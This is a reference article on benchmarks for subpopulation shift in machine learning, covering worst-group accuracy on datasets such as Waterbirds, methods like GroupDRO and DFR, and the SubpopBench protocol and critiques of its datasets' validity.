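# Benchmarks for subpopulation shift: comparing methods on worst-group accuracy

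## Subpopulation shift, worst-group accuracy and the need for a common protocol

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. For instance, a model that reads chest X-rays may be trained on mostly young patients and then used in a clinic where most patients are old. Its average accuracy on held-out data can be high even if it fails on a rare group, because that group adds few examples to the average. Researchers therefore score models by worst-group accuracy (WGA), the accuracy on the group where the model performs worst, and have proposed many training methods to raise it.

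Those methods are hard to compare because a score depends on the choice of dataset, on who may see the group labels (annotations that say which group an example belongs to), on how widely the researchers search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and on which saved version of the model they keep. For years researchers made these choices differently from paper to paper. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran 20 methods on 12 datasets under one procedure and released the code as SubpopBench.

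### Groups and attributes in the Waterbirds dataset

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019). It combines two older image collections, with each bird cut out of its photograph and pasted onto a new background, either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the class is the kind of bird. The background is an attribute, meaning a property of an example other than its class. A group is a subpopulation, usually one combination of class and attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups.

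In the training set 95 per cent of the birds of each class sit on the matching background. In the validation and test sets each class divides evenly between the two. The background therefore predicts the class in training and tells a model nothing at test time, which makes it a spurious correlation: a link between attribute and class that holds in the training data but not in the test data. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without labels, gives these counts:

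| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Two widely used papers swap the names of the Waterbirds groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the group of 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the group of 56 as landbirds on water, which reverses both class and background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the sizes in the same swapped order. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land. Their construction also suggests this, because they count 17 named kinds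 of seabird and waterfowl as waterbirds and every other species in the collection as a landbird, so landbirds should be the larger class. The swap doesn't affect WGA, because the minimum over the four groups is the same whatever they are called, but it misleads readers who want to know which birds a model gets wrong.

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95 per cent, but would get all 240 images in the two small groups wrong (calculated for this reference). Real networks fail in the same way, but less severely. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way in 2019, it reached 97.3 per cent average accuracy on the Waterbirds test set and 60.0 per cent on the worst group. The problem persists in newer models, and *ProME* (2026), a proposal for training without group labels, still starts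 from the observation that average accuracy hides failures on rare groups.

Even "average accuracy" has two meanings on this dataset. Because the test set is more balanced than the training set, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Yang and colleagues use plain accuracy over all test samples. The background-only model would score 95 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent by the second (also calculated for this reference).

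### Worst-group accuracy and the worst-group objective

For a classifier $f$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ test examples, the accuracy on the group is the share of those examples that $f$ labels correctly, and WGA is the lowest of these shares:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

Training works with a loss $\ell$, a number that measures how bad a prediction is and that changes smoothly as the model changes, where accuracy jumps. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, the expected loss on the group is $R_g(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(y,f(x))]$. The worst-group objective is to find the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

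$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_g(f).$$

This looks like a guard against a single bad case, but it covers every possible mix of the groups. Suppose the data in use contain the groups in unknown shares $\beta_g$, which are non-negative and add up to one. The expected loss is then the weighted average $\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight falls on the worst group. Hence

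$$\sup_\beta \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f)=\max_g R_g(f),$$

and a model that minimises the right-hand side has the best possible guarantee against whatever mix turns up. Sagawa and colleagues make the same point in the language of linear programming, where the optimum lies at a corner of the set of allowed mixes.

Suppose a hypothetical model has error rates of 1 per cent for landbirds on land, 20 per cent for landbirds on water, 40 per cent for waterbirds on land and 5 per cent for waterbirds on water. Its overall error is 3.1 per cent with the group proportions of the Waterbirds training set and 13.2 per cent with those of the test set. No mix of the four groups can raise the overall error above 40 per cent, and it reaches 40 per cent only if every image shows a waterbird on land.

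The guarantee depends on the groups staying the same while their shares change, which *ProME* assumes in its definition of the problem. This assumption can fail, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost a good deal of WGA when the mix of species within a small Waterbirds group changed. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the class is blond or not blond hair and the attribute is gender, one strong competitor fell by about 34.7 per cent when the makeup of the smallest group changed.

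The guarantee can also reduce accuracy on the mixes that do occur, and the worst mix may never be one of them. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison of 2019, optimising the worst-group objective raised WGA on Waterbirds from 63.7 to 91.4 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 97.0 to 93.5. That trade-off is worthwhile for many purposes, but Yang and colleagues concede that someone who cares only about overall accuracy on data like the training data would be worse off with such a method.

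Papers also define the score differently. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, the usual 16 groups pair each of eight demographic identities with each class. These groups overlap because a comment can mention more than one identity. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) takes the lowest accuracy among four groups for each attribute, then averages these minima over the attributes. This average is never lower than the lowest minimum, so it can make a model look better than a WGA taken over all the groups at once. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses adjusted accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, in its theory because a mean is smooth and a minimum is not. It also reports WGA.

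Computing WGA requires group labels. Without them, researchers can still compute worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the classes. When each group lies within a single class, a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so worst-class accuracy is always at least as high as WGA. The imaginary model above would have a worst-class accuracy of 77.5 per cent on the Waterbirds test set and a WGA of 60 per cent.

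### What the methods change

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimises the average loss over the training examples. Every example counts equally, so large groups dominate the average. ERM needs no group labels and is the baseline for the other methods.

Reweighting weights each example's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group, or of its class where group labels are missing. Resampling changes the training data instead, either by drawing equally often from every group or by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, discarding would keep 56 images per group, 224 in all.

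The two kinds of balancing aim at the same weighted loss but can give different results. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that for networks large enough to fit every training example, discarding part of the majority gave low error on the minority, while upweighting the minority did not. The terms are also used inconsistently. What Idrissi and colleagues call reweighting changes the probability of drawing an example, which SubpopBench would count as resampling.

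GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains the model directly on the worst-group objective. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each model update by the weight of the example's group. This requires group labels on the training data. Unlike the fixed weights used in reweighting, these weights change with the losses. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses some fixed weighting would lead to the same model, and gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, the kind that neural networks have.

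The GroupDRO objective alone did not raise WGA in their 2019 experiments. With default settings, the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was near zero and GroupDRO had almost no loss left to reduce. On CelebA it scored 41.1 per cent WGA, the same as ERM. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which stopped the networks from fitting the training images so closely, GroupDRO scored 86.7 per cent and ERM 37.8. Two years later, Idrissi and colleagues found that resampling to equal group sizes came within 1.7 points of GroupDRO on average over four datasets.

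Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) tries to identify the neglected examples without group labels on the training data. It trains a first model briefly by ERM, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first model got wrong are repeated many times. JTT assumes that a briefly trained model relies on the spurious correlation, so its mistakes fall mostly in the small groups.

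*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents LISA, which pairs two examples that share a class but differ in attribute, or share an attribute but differ in class. It then trains on a weighted average of the two inputs and of their labels. For example, blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land mixes the backgrounds but leaves the label unchanged, so the background is no longer a useful clue to the class.

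The last two methods change only how the network's final layer is trained. This layer turns the features that the earlier layers compute into a choice of class. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) introduced classifier re-training (CRT) for data where some classes are far rarer than others. CRT trains a network normally, freezes the features, resets the final layer and retrains it, drawing examples equally often from each class.

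Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) also trains by ERM, then replaces the final layer. It fits the new layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from every group, using a penalty that lets the layer ignore irrelevant features. The case for DFR rests on a 2022 experiment in which a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds had a WGA of 73.8 per cent on the ordinary test images and 93.7 per cent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight. Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that this diagnosis holds for only some kinds of subpopulation shift.

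### From DomainBed to SubpopBench

A paper introducing a new method normally includes a table in which it beats its predecessors, but old scores for those predecessors can make the gain look larger. In Yao and colleagues' 2022 table, the ERM and upweighting scores for Waterbirds and CelebA match to the decimal those that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019, presumably because Yao and colleagues reused them. LISA leads ERM in that table by 25.5 points on Waterbirds, 89.2 per cent to 63.7. Idrissi and colleagues had meanwhile reached 85.5 per cent with ERM, and against that score the lead would have been under four points. This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong, but a reader cannot tell from the table how much of the gain comes from LISA and how much from comparing it with a 2019 ERM score that other researchers had beaten by 2021 with the same kind of network.

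Several benchmarks had by then begun to standardise parts of the procedure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed in 2020 for a related problem, domain generalisation, where the test data come from sources absent from training. DomainBed tunes every method with the same number of random draws from a stated range of hyperparameters, and SubpopBench follows this routine.

BREEDS, from Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry in the same year, standardised how datasets are made. It uses WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to group ImageNet's image classes into broader ones. Models are then trained on some of the subclasses and tested on others. WILDS, from Koh and colleagues in 2021, covered both domain generalisation and subpopulation shift. It introduced the standard splits and 16-group score that later papers use for CivilComments, but according to Yang and colleagues it compared only four methods,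 over five datasets.

Idrissi and colleagues came closest to a common protocol for WGA itself. They compared seven methods on four datasets, trying 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method on each dataset and running every combination five times. However, all four datasets came from the literature on spurious correlations. SubpopBench kept the equal search and added more methods, medical data, and separate results for different amounts of group information.

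### The SubpopBench protocol

The procedure of Yang and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Take 12 datasets with fixed training, validation and test splits (six of images, three of chest X-rays, two of general text and one of clinical notes), which between them cover spurious correlations, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation.
2. Choose a label setting: group labels on both training and validation data, on validation data only, or on neither, in which case methods that need groups treat each class as a group.
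3. For each method on each dataset, draw 16 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
4. Keep the combination with the highest WGA on the validation data, or the highest worst-class accuracy if those data carry no group labels.
5. Train again with that combination under three seeds, the numbers that fix a run's randomness, and report the mean and standard deviation.
6. Set out WGA in a table beside other metrics, among them average and adjusted accuracy, precision, F1-score and calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy.

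On each dataset, all methods also start from the same network and train for the same number of steps. The network is a pretrained ResNet-50 for most image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model, for the general text datasets. Training lasts from 5,000 steps on Waterbirds to 30,000 on the larger datasets.

Yang and colleagues report their main results for the setting with no group labels at all, which they call the hardest and most realistic. Three of the 20 methods need group labels, which leaves 17. We calculate that running those 17 on 12 datasets takes 3,264 training runs for the search and 612 for the final scores. Across all three label settings, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models.

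## Choosing datasets and checking what they measure

A rare group can be hard for a model for several reasons. The background misleads it in Waterbirds, while in a hospital dataset the trouble may simply be that few patients die. A method that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the other, so the choice of datasets goes a long way towards deciding which methods look good. Yang and colleagues describe each of their 12 datasets by its task, its attribute and the types of shift it contains:

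| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group | Types of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 196 | Spurious correlation |
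| ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | Background, unlabelled | 183,006 | Unknown | Attribute generalisation |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object, plant or animal | 6 settings, such as grass or water | 62,657 | 0 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalisation |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of living thing | Subclass, unlabelled | 39,780 | Unknown | Attribute generalisation |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 | Attribute imbalance |
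| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | 8 demographic identities | 148,304 | 1,003 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MIMICNotes | Death of a hospital patient | Gender | 16,149 | 676 | Class imbalance |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray with or without a finding | Race and gender, 6 combinations | 303,591 | 7,846 | Attribute imbalance |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with or without a finding | Race and gender, 6 combinations | 167,093 | 506 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
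| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia or not | Hospital | 338,134 | 574 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |

Several of these datasets were adapted from earlier ones. NICO++ is a domain-generalisation dataset, and Yang and colleagues removed from its training data every combination of class and setting with fewer than 75 images, so some groups appear only in validation and testing. In ImageNetBG, models train on ordinary photographs and are tested on images that place each object against the background of another, randomly chosen photograph. In Living17, which comes from BREEDS, a model might train on some species of bear and be tested on others. CXRMultisite merges X-rays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR) and from Stanford (CheXpert), subsampled so that 90 per cent of the pneumonia patients come from Boston and 90 per cent of the healthy ones from Stanford.

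### How the four types of shift follow from Bayes' rule

Yang and colleagues treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the class (the shape of the bird), and attributes $a$, which do not (the background). By Bayes' rule the probability of class $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}},a\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x_{\text{core}},a)}.$$

Each joint probability splits in two, since $P(x_{\text{core}},a\mid y)=P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)\,P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ and $P(x_{\text{core}},a)=P(x_{\text{core}})\,P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})$. Regrouping the factors gives

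$$P(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}}\cdot\underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

The core term measures how strongly the core features point to the class, and Yang and colleagues assume that it stays the same between training and test. Whatever changes must then come in through the attribute term or the class term:

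- **Spurious correlation.** In training, the attribute is far more common with one class than it is overall. The attribute term for that pair is well above one, and it raises the model's confidence in the class whenever the attribute appears. In the test data the term is one.
- **Attribute imbalance.** Within a class, some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but not in the test data.
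- **Class imbalance.** $P(y)$ is much larger for some classes than for others in training but not in the test data, which tilts every prediction towards the common classes.
- **Attribute generalisation.** The test data contain attribute values for which $P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})$ was zero in training, so the training data offer no estimate of the term at all.

The formula is more useful for classifying shifts than for explaining the harm they do. If the core features fully determined the class, the attribute would add no information and its term would equal one, however strongly the attribute and class were correlated. A spurious correlation can therefore mislead only a model that has not learned to predict the class reliably from the core features. Yang and colleagues also trace the harm of attribute imbalance to the attribute term, but that term stays at one when the attribute is equally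 rare in every class. The more likely problem then is that the network has too few examples with that attribute to learn from.

The definitions also assume balanced test data, but the test sets of the three X-ray datasets aren't balanced. Yang and colleagues split each dataset at random into training, validation and test sets, so the group proportions hardly differ between training and test. The shift in these datasets comes from scoring by WGA, which depends only on accuracy within each group and not on how common the groups are.

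### Measuring the strength of a shift

For spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information (NMI), which is zero when attribute and class are independent and one when each determines the other:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(A;Y)=\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},\qquad I(A;Y)=\sum_{a,y}p(a,y)\ln\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$ is the entropy of the class, a measure of how evenly the examples spread over the classes, and $H(A)$ is the same for the attribute. The fraction inside the logarithm equals $p(a\mid y)/p(a)$, which is the attribute term with the core features left out. Mutual information is thus the average logarithm of a simplified attribute term. The group counts of the Waterbirds training set give these values (calculated for this reference):

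| Group | Share of training set | Share if bird and background were independent | Ratio | Contribution to $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.7295 | 0.5691 | 1.28 | 0.181 |
| Landbird on water | 0.0384 | 0.1987 | 0.19 | −0.063 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.0117 | 0.1720 | 0.07 | −0.031 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2204 | 0.0601 | 3.67 | 0.287 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.373 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The training images show 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, which gives a class entropy of 0.542. Of the backgrounds, 3,554 are land and 1,241 are water, which gives an attribute entropy of 0.572. The result is $2\times0.373/(0.542+0.572)=0.67$, the figure Yang and colleagues report. The ratio in the third row is 0.07 because waterbirds appear in about 23 per cent of all training images but in under 2 per cent of those with a land background.

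For the two kinds of imbalance, the measure is entropy divided by its largest possible value, so that one means perfectly even. Ten of the datasets have attribute labels:

| Dataset | NMI | Evenness of attributes | Evenness of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
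| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| MIMICNotes | below 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

Waterbirds is an outlier, as papers on spurious correlations also routinely use MultiNLI and CivilComments, which by this measure hardly contain one. In CheXpert, race and gender are almost independent of whether the X-ray shows a finding, and the classes split about 90 to 10, so any poor performance on its rare groups must come mostly from causes other than a link between attribute and class. The labels in the first table don't match these numbers exactly. NICO++ is labeled class-imbalanced with an evenness of 0.98, while MIMIC-CXR, at 0.97, is not.

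NMI can be low despite a strong correlation if one class is rare. In CXRMultisite, the hospital matches the diagnosis for 90 per cent of patients in each class, yet NMI is only 0.13 because fewer than 2 per cent of the patients have pneumonia. With equally common classes and equally common hospitals, the same 90 per cent match would give an NMI of 0.53 (calculated for this reference). The correlation in CelebA is similarly lopsided, with men making up only about 6 per cent of the blond faces but almost half of the others.

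NMI is also computed from the labels alone, so it doesn't depend on whether a network can detect the attribute in the input. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect networks to easily detect most of the attributes in their datasets. A group at Meta tested how much detectability matters.

### Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) took the scores that Yang and colleagues had published and correlated them between datasets. If all the datasets measured the same skill, a method that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains the final layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

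That reversal depends on whether group labels are available. Without them, DFR was the best method on both datasets, with 89.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 38.0 on NICO++. In a smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues where group labels were available, DFR scored 90.2 on Waterbirds but 20.0 on NICO++, five points below ERM. Some of the apparent disagreement between datasets is therefore an interaction between dataset and label setting.

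Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark of spurious correlations, and a test for each:

1. **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy over the groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. They measure the standard deviation of WGA over the methods.
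3. **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third test needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that three things matter: how often attribute and class occur together, how easily a model can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the class. NMI covers only the co-occurrence. They combine all three in a statistic $K$, which compares two trained models on the worst test group (WG):

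$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

$M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained in the ordinary way, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with reweighting by group size. A large $K$ means the reweighted model gives the true labels of the worst group a much higher probability than the ordinary model. Bell and colleagues call $K$ a Bayes factor, but it is a likelihood ratio between two trained models. A Bayes factor would average over all the settings of a model's weights.

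They checked $K$ by altering images. On Waterbirds and CelebA, $K$ rose as they strengthened the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, adding noise to the backgrounds lowered $K$ and adding noise to the birds raised it, as expected if $K$ reflects how readily a model relies on the background. Computing $K$ with GroupDRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values (a correlation of 0.97).

The best argument for $K$ comes from two datasets that Bell and colleagues built with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds puts the birds in front of urban or rural scenes. Animals vs. Plants pairs the class with the photograph's continent of origin, Asia or Europe. A simple classifier could not predict the continent from the image better than chance. Because all three datasets have the same group sizes, they have the same NMI, 0.67, but $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and Citybirds and 0.22 for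 Animals vs. Plants.

The next table gives their results for ten benchmarks, including CMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious attribute. The convergent-validity column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so a higher value is better. CBLoss, the best method on CheXpert, gives rare classes more weight, based on an estimate of how much information their examples carry.

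| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method | Its WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | LISA | 86.98 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | Reweighting | 90.50 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | DFR | 87.78 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | CBLoss | 75.08 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | GroupDRO | 72.53 |
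| CMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | LISA | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | Resampling | 80.00 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | CRT | 78.22 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | GroupDRO | 91.75 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | GroupDRO | 75.58 |

ImageNetBG meets none of the three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but fail convergent validity. Bell and colleagues accept NICO++ as valid even though it has the lowest $K$, −0.47.

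The verdict on ImageNetBG is convincing, but only for SubpopBench's version of the dataset. That version has no background labels, so its groups are just the nine classes, and an ERM model's accuracy barely varies between them. A model could still fail badly on particular backgrounds without these scores showing it.

The case against MultiNLI is weaker. Bell and colleagues say that $K$ values from an image network and a language network are not comparable, and they leave CivilComments out of a later test for that reason. MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text datasets in the comparison, so the slope used to fail MultiNLI must rest largely on comparisons between image and language networks. The paper also sets no explicit cut-offs. On discriminative power, Animals vs. Plants passes with 2.96 and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16.

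CheXpert raises a more basic doubt about $K$, because its value of 1.35 is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds even though race and gender have almost no correlation with the class. Class imbalance is the more likely cause. Weighting examples by group size also evens out the classes, so $M_{\text{RW}}$ can beat $M_{\text{ERM}}$ on a rare class without any spurious correlation. The milder class imbalance in Animals vs. Plants did little to raise $K$, but that is also a much easier task. $K$ is probably best read as a measure of how much group reweighting helps the worst group, for whatever reason.

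### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset compute its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that did best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one, including Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, grouped by region. They compared the advice with using GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with using resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

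| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Method chosen | Its WGA (%) | GroupDRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | CBLoss | 87.41 | 87.22 | 85.37 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | Reweighting | 73.95 | 71.82 | 74.21 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.52 | 89.46 | 88.16 |
| CMNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.09 | 70.83 | 70.99 |
| MetaShift | CMNIST | LISA | 72.31 | 75.90 | 80.00 |
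| NICO++ | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.56 | 33.33 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.68 | 84.79 | 85.57 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.25 | 58.65 | 58.81 |

The closest benchmark gave the best of the three choices in five of the eight cases, counting a tie on NICO++. The wins are at most 1.1 points over the better alternative, while the loss on MetaShift is 7.7 points. Averaged over the eight datasets, following the advice yields 71.8 per cent, compared with 72.3 for using resampling everywhere and 71.5 for using GroupDRO everywhere (calculated for this reference). Resampling is also simpler because it doesn't require estimating $K$. Bell and colleagues conclude only that the closest benchmark "may improve performance".

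They acknowledge other limits. All three tests need group labels, and $K$ becomes less reliable as label errors increase. Standard deviations are sensitive to outliers. A benchmark might also fail a test yet meet the requirement behind it, so they advise weighing several kinds of evidence. For MultiNLI, they fault its use for a purpose its makers never intended, rather than the dataset itself.

Bell and colleagues object to CelebA on ethical grounds, although it does well on all three tests. The task links hair colour to a binary gender that an outside annotator assigned from a photograph. They argue that this reinforces ideas about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark. Many still use it. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports results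 on CMNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses the same three image datasets.

### Benchmarks that do not penalise spurious features

Relying on a spurious correlation in the training data doesn't lower a model's test accuracy if the correlation also holds in the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is the case in many popular benchmarks. They set out to explain why plain ERM often achieves the best accuracy on test data from a new distribution, which should not happen if it relies on cues that are misleading there.

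Salaudeen and colleagues check benchmarks for a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher accuracy on data like the training data also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted test data. They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should not appear under those conditions. They call a benchmark misspecified if it does show this correlation.

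On Waterbirds, for example, the background-only model scores 95 per cent on data with the training proportions but 50 per cent on the test set. A hypothetical model that used only the bird, and recognised nine out of ten in every group, would score 90 per cent on both. If test accuracy is plotted against accuracy at the training proportions, the line through these two models slopes downward.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that Salaudeen and colleagues applied the test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that many of the image datasets failed it. Those suites were built mainly for domain generalisation, so the finding applies only partly to SubpopBench. DomainBed does include the coloured digits that Bell and colleagues used, and CivilComments belongs to both WILDS and SubpopBench. Salaudeen and colleagues found that spurious correlations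 were a real concern in CivilComments, which supports using it to test for them despite its NMI of 0.02.

The same article describes a shortcut that the chest X-ray datasets in SubpopBench may not reveal. In a 2019 study, a model trained to detect collapsed lungs had learned to rely on the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. Because WGA covers only labelled attributes, such a model could still have a respectable WGA when groups are defined by race and gender.

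A follow-up suggests that the pattern can mislead in the other direction. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for coherent subsets in which the line reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They report that such subsets sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Pooling all the examples had hidden them, much as average accuracy hides a failing group. Accuracy on the line in a whole test set therefore doesn't prove that spurious correlations are harmless there.

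The lack of a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. *Accuracy on the wrong line* finds that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Anyone using this pattern to vet a dataset should first check for mislabelled examples.

### Datasets built to fix these faults

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and one labelled attribute, and every group in the test data also appears in training. Several newer datasets relax one or more of these restrictions.

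*Spawrious* (2023) consists of generated images of dog breeds against different backgrounds. Its simpler version ties each breed to one background. The many-to-many version ties a set of breeds to a set of backgrounds, a kind of correlation that earlier benchmarks did not explicitly include. The backgrounds are complex scenes, so they are a more realistic distraction than the colours in CMNIST.

SpuCo, which Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a software package with two image datasets. SpuCoMNIST uses handwritten digits and lets researchers set the noise level and how hard the spurious feature is to learn. SpuCoAnimals uses ImageNet photographs and is meant to be closer to the correlations found in real-world data. Bell and colleagues took from this work the warning that well-tuned ERM can be surprisingly robust, which is one reason they made ERM failure a requirement.

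UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), has two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object in the scene predict the label in training. Methods that reduced a model's reliance on one shortcut tended to increase its reliance on the other. SubpopBench could not have detected this because it considers only one attribute at a time, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation. A model trained with a method that scores well on Waterbirds might therefore rely on some other, unlabelled cue instead of the background.

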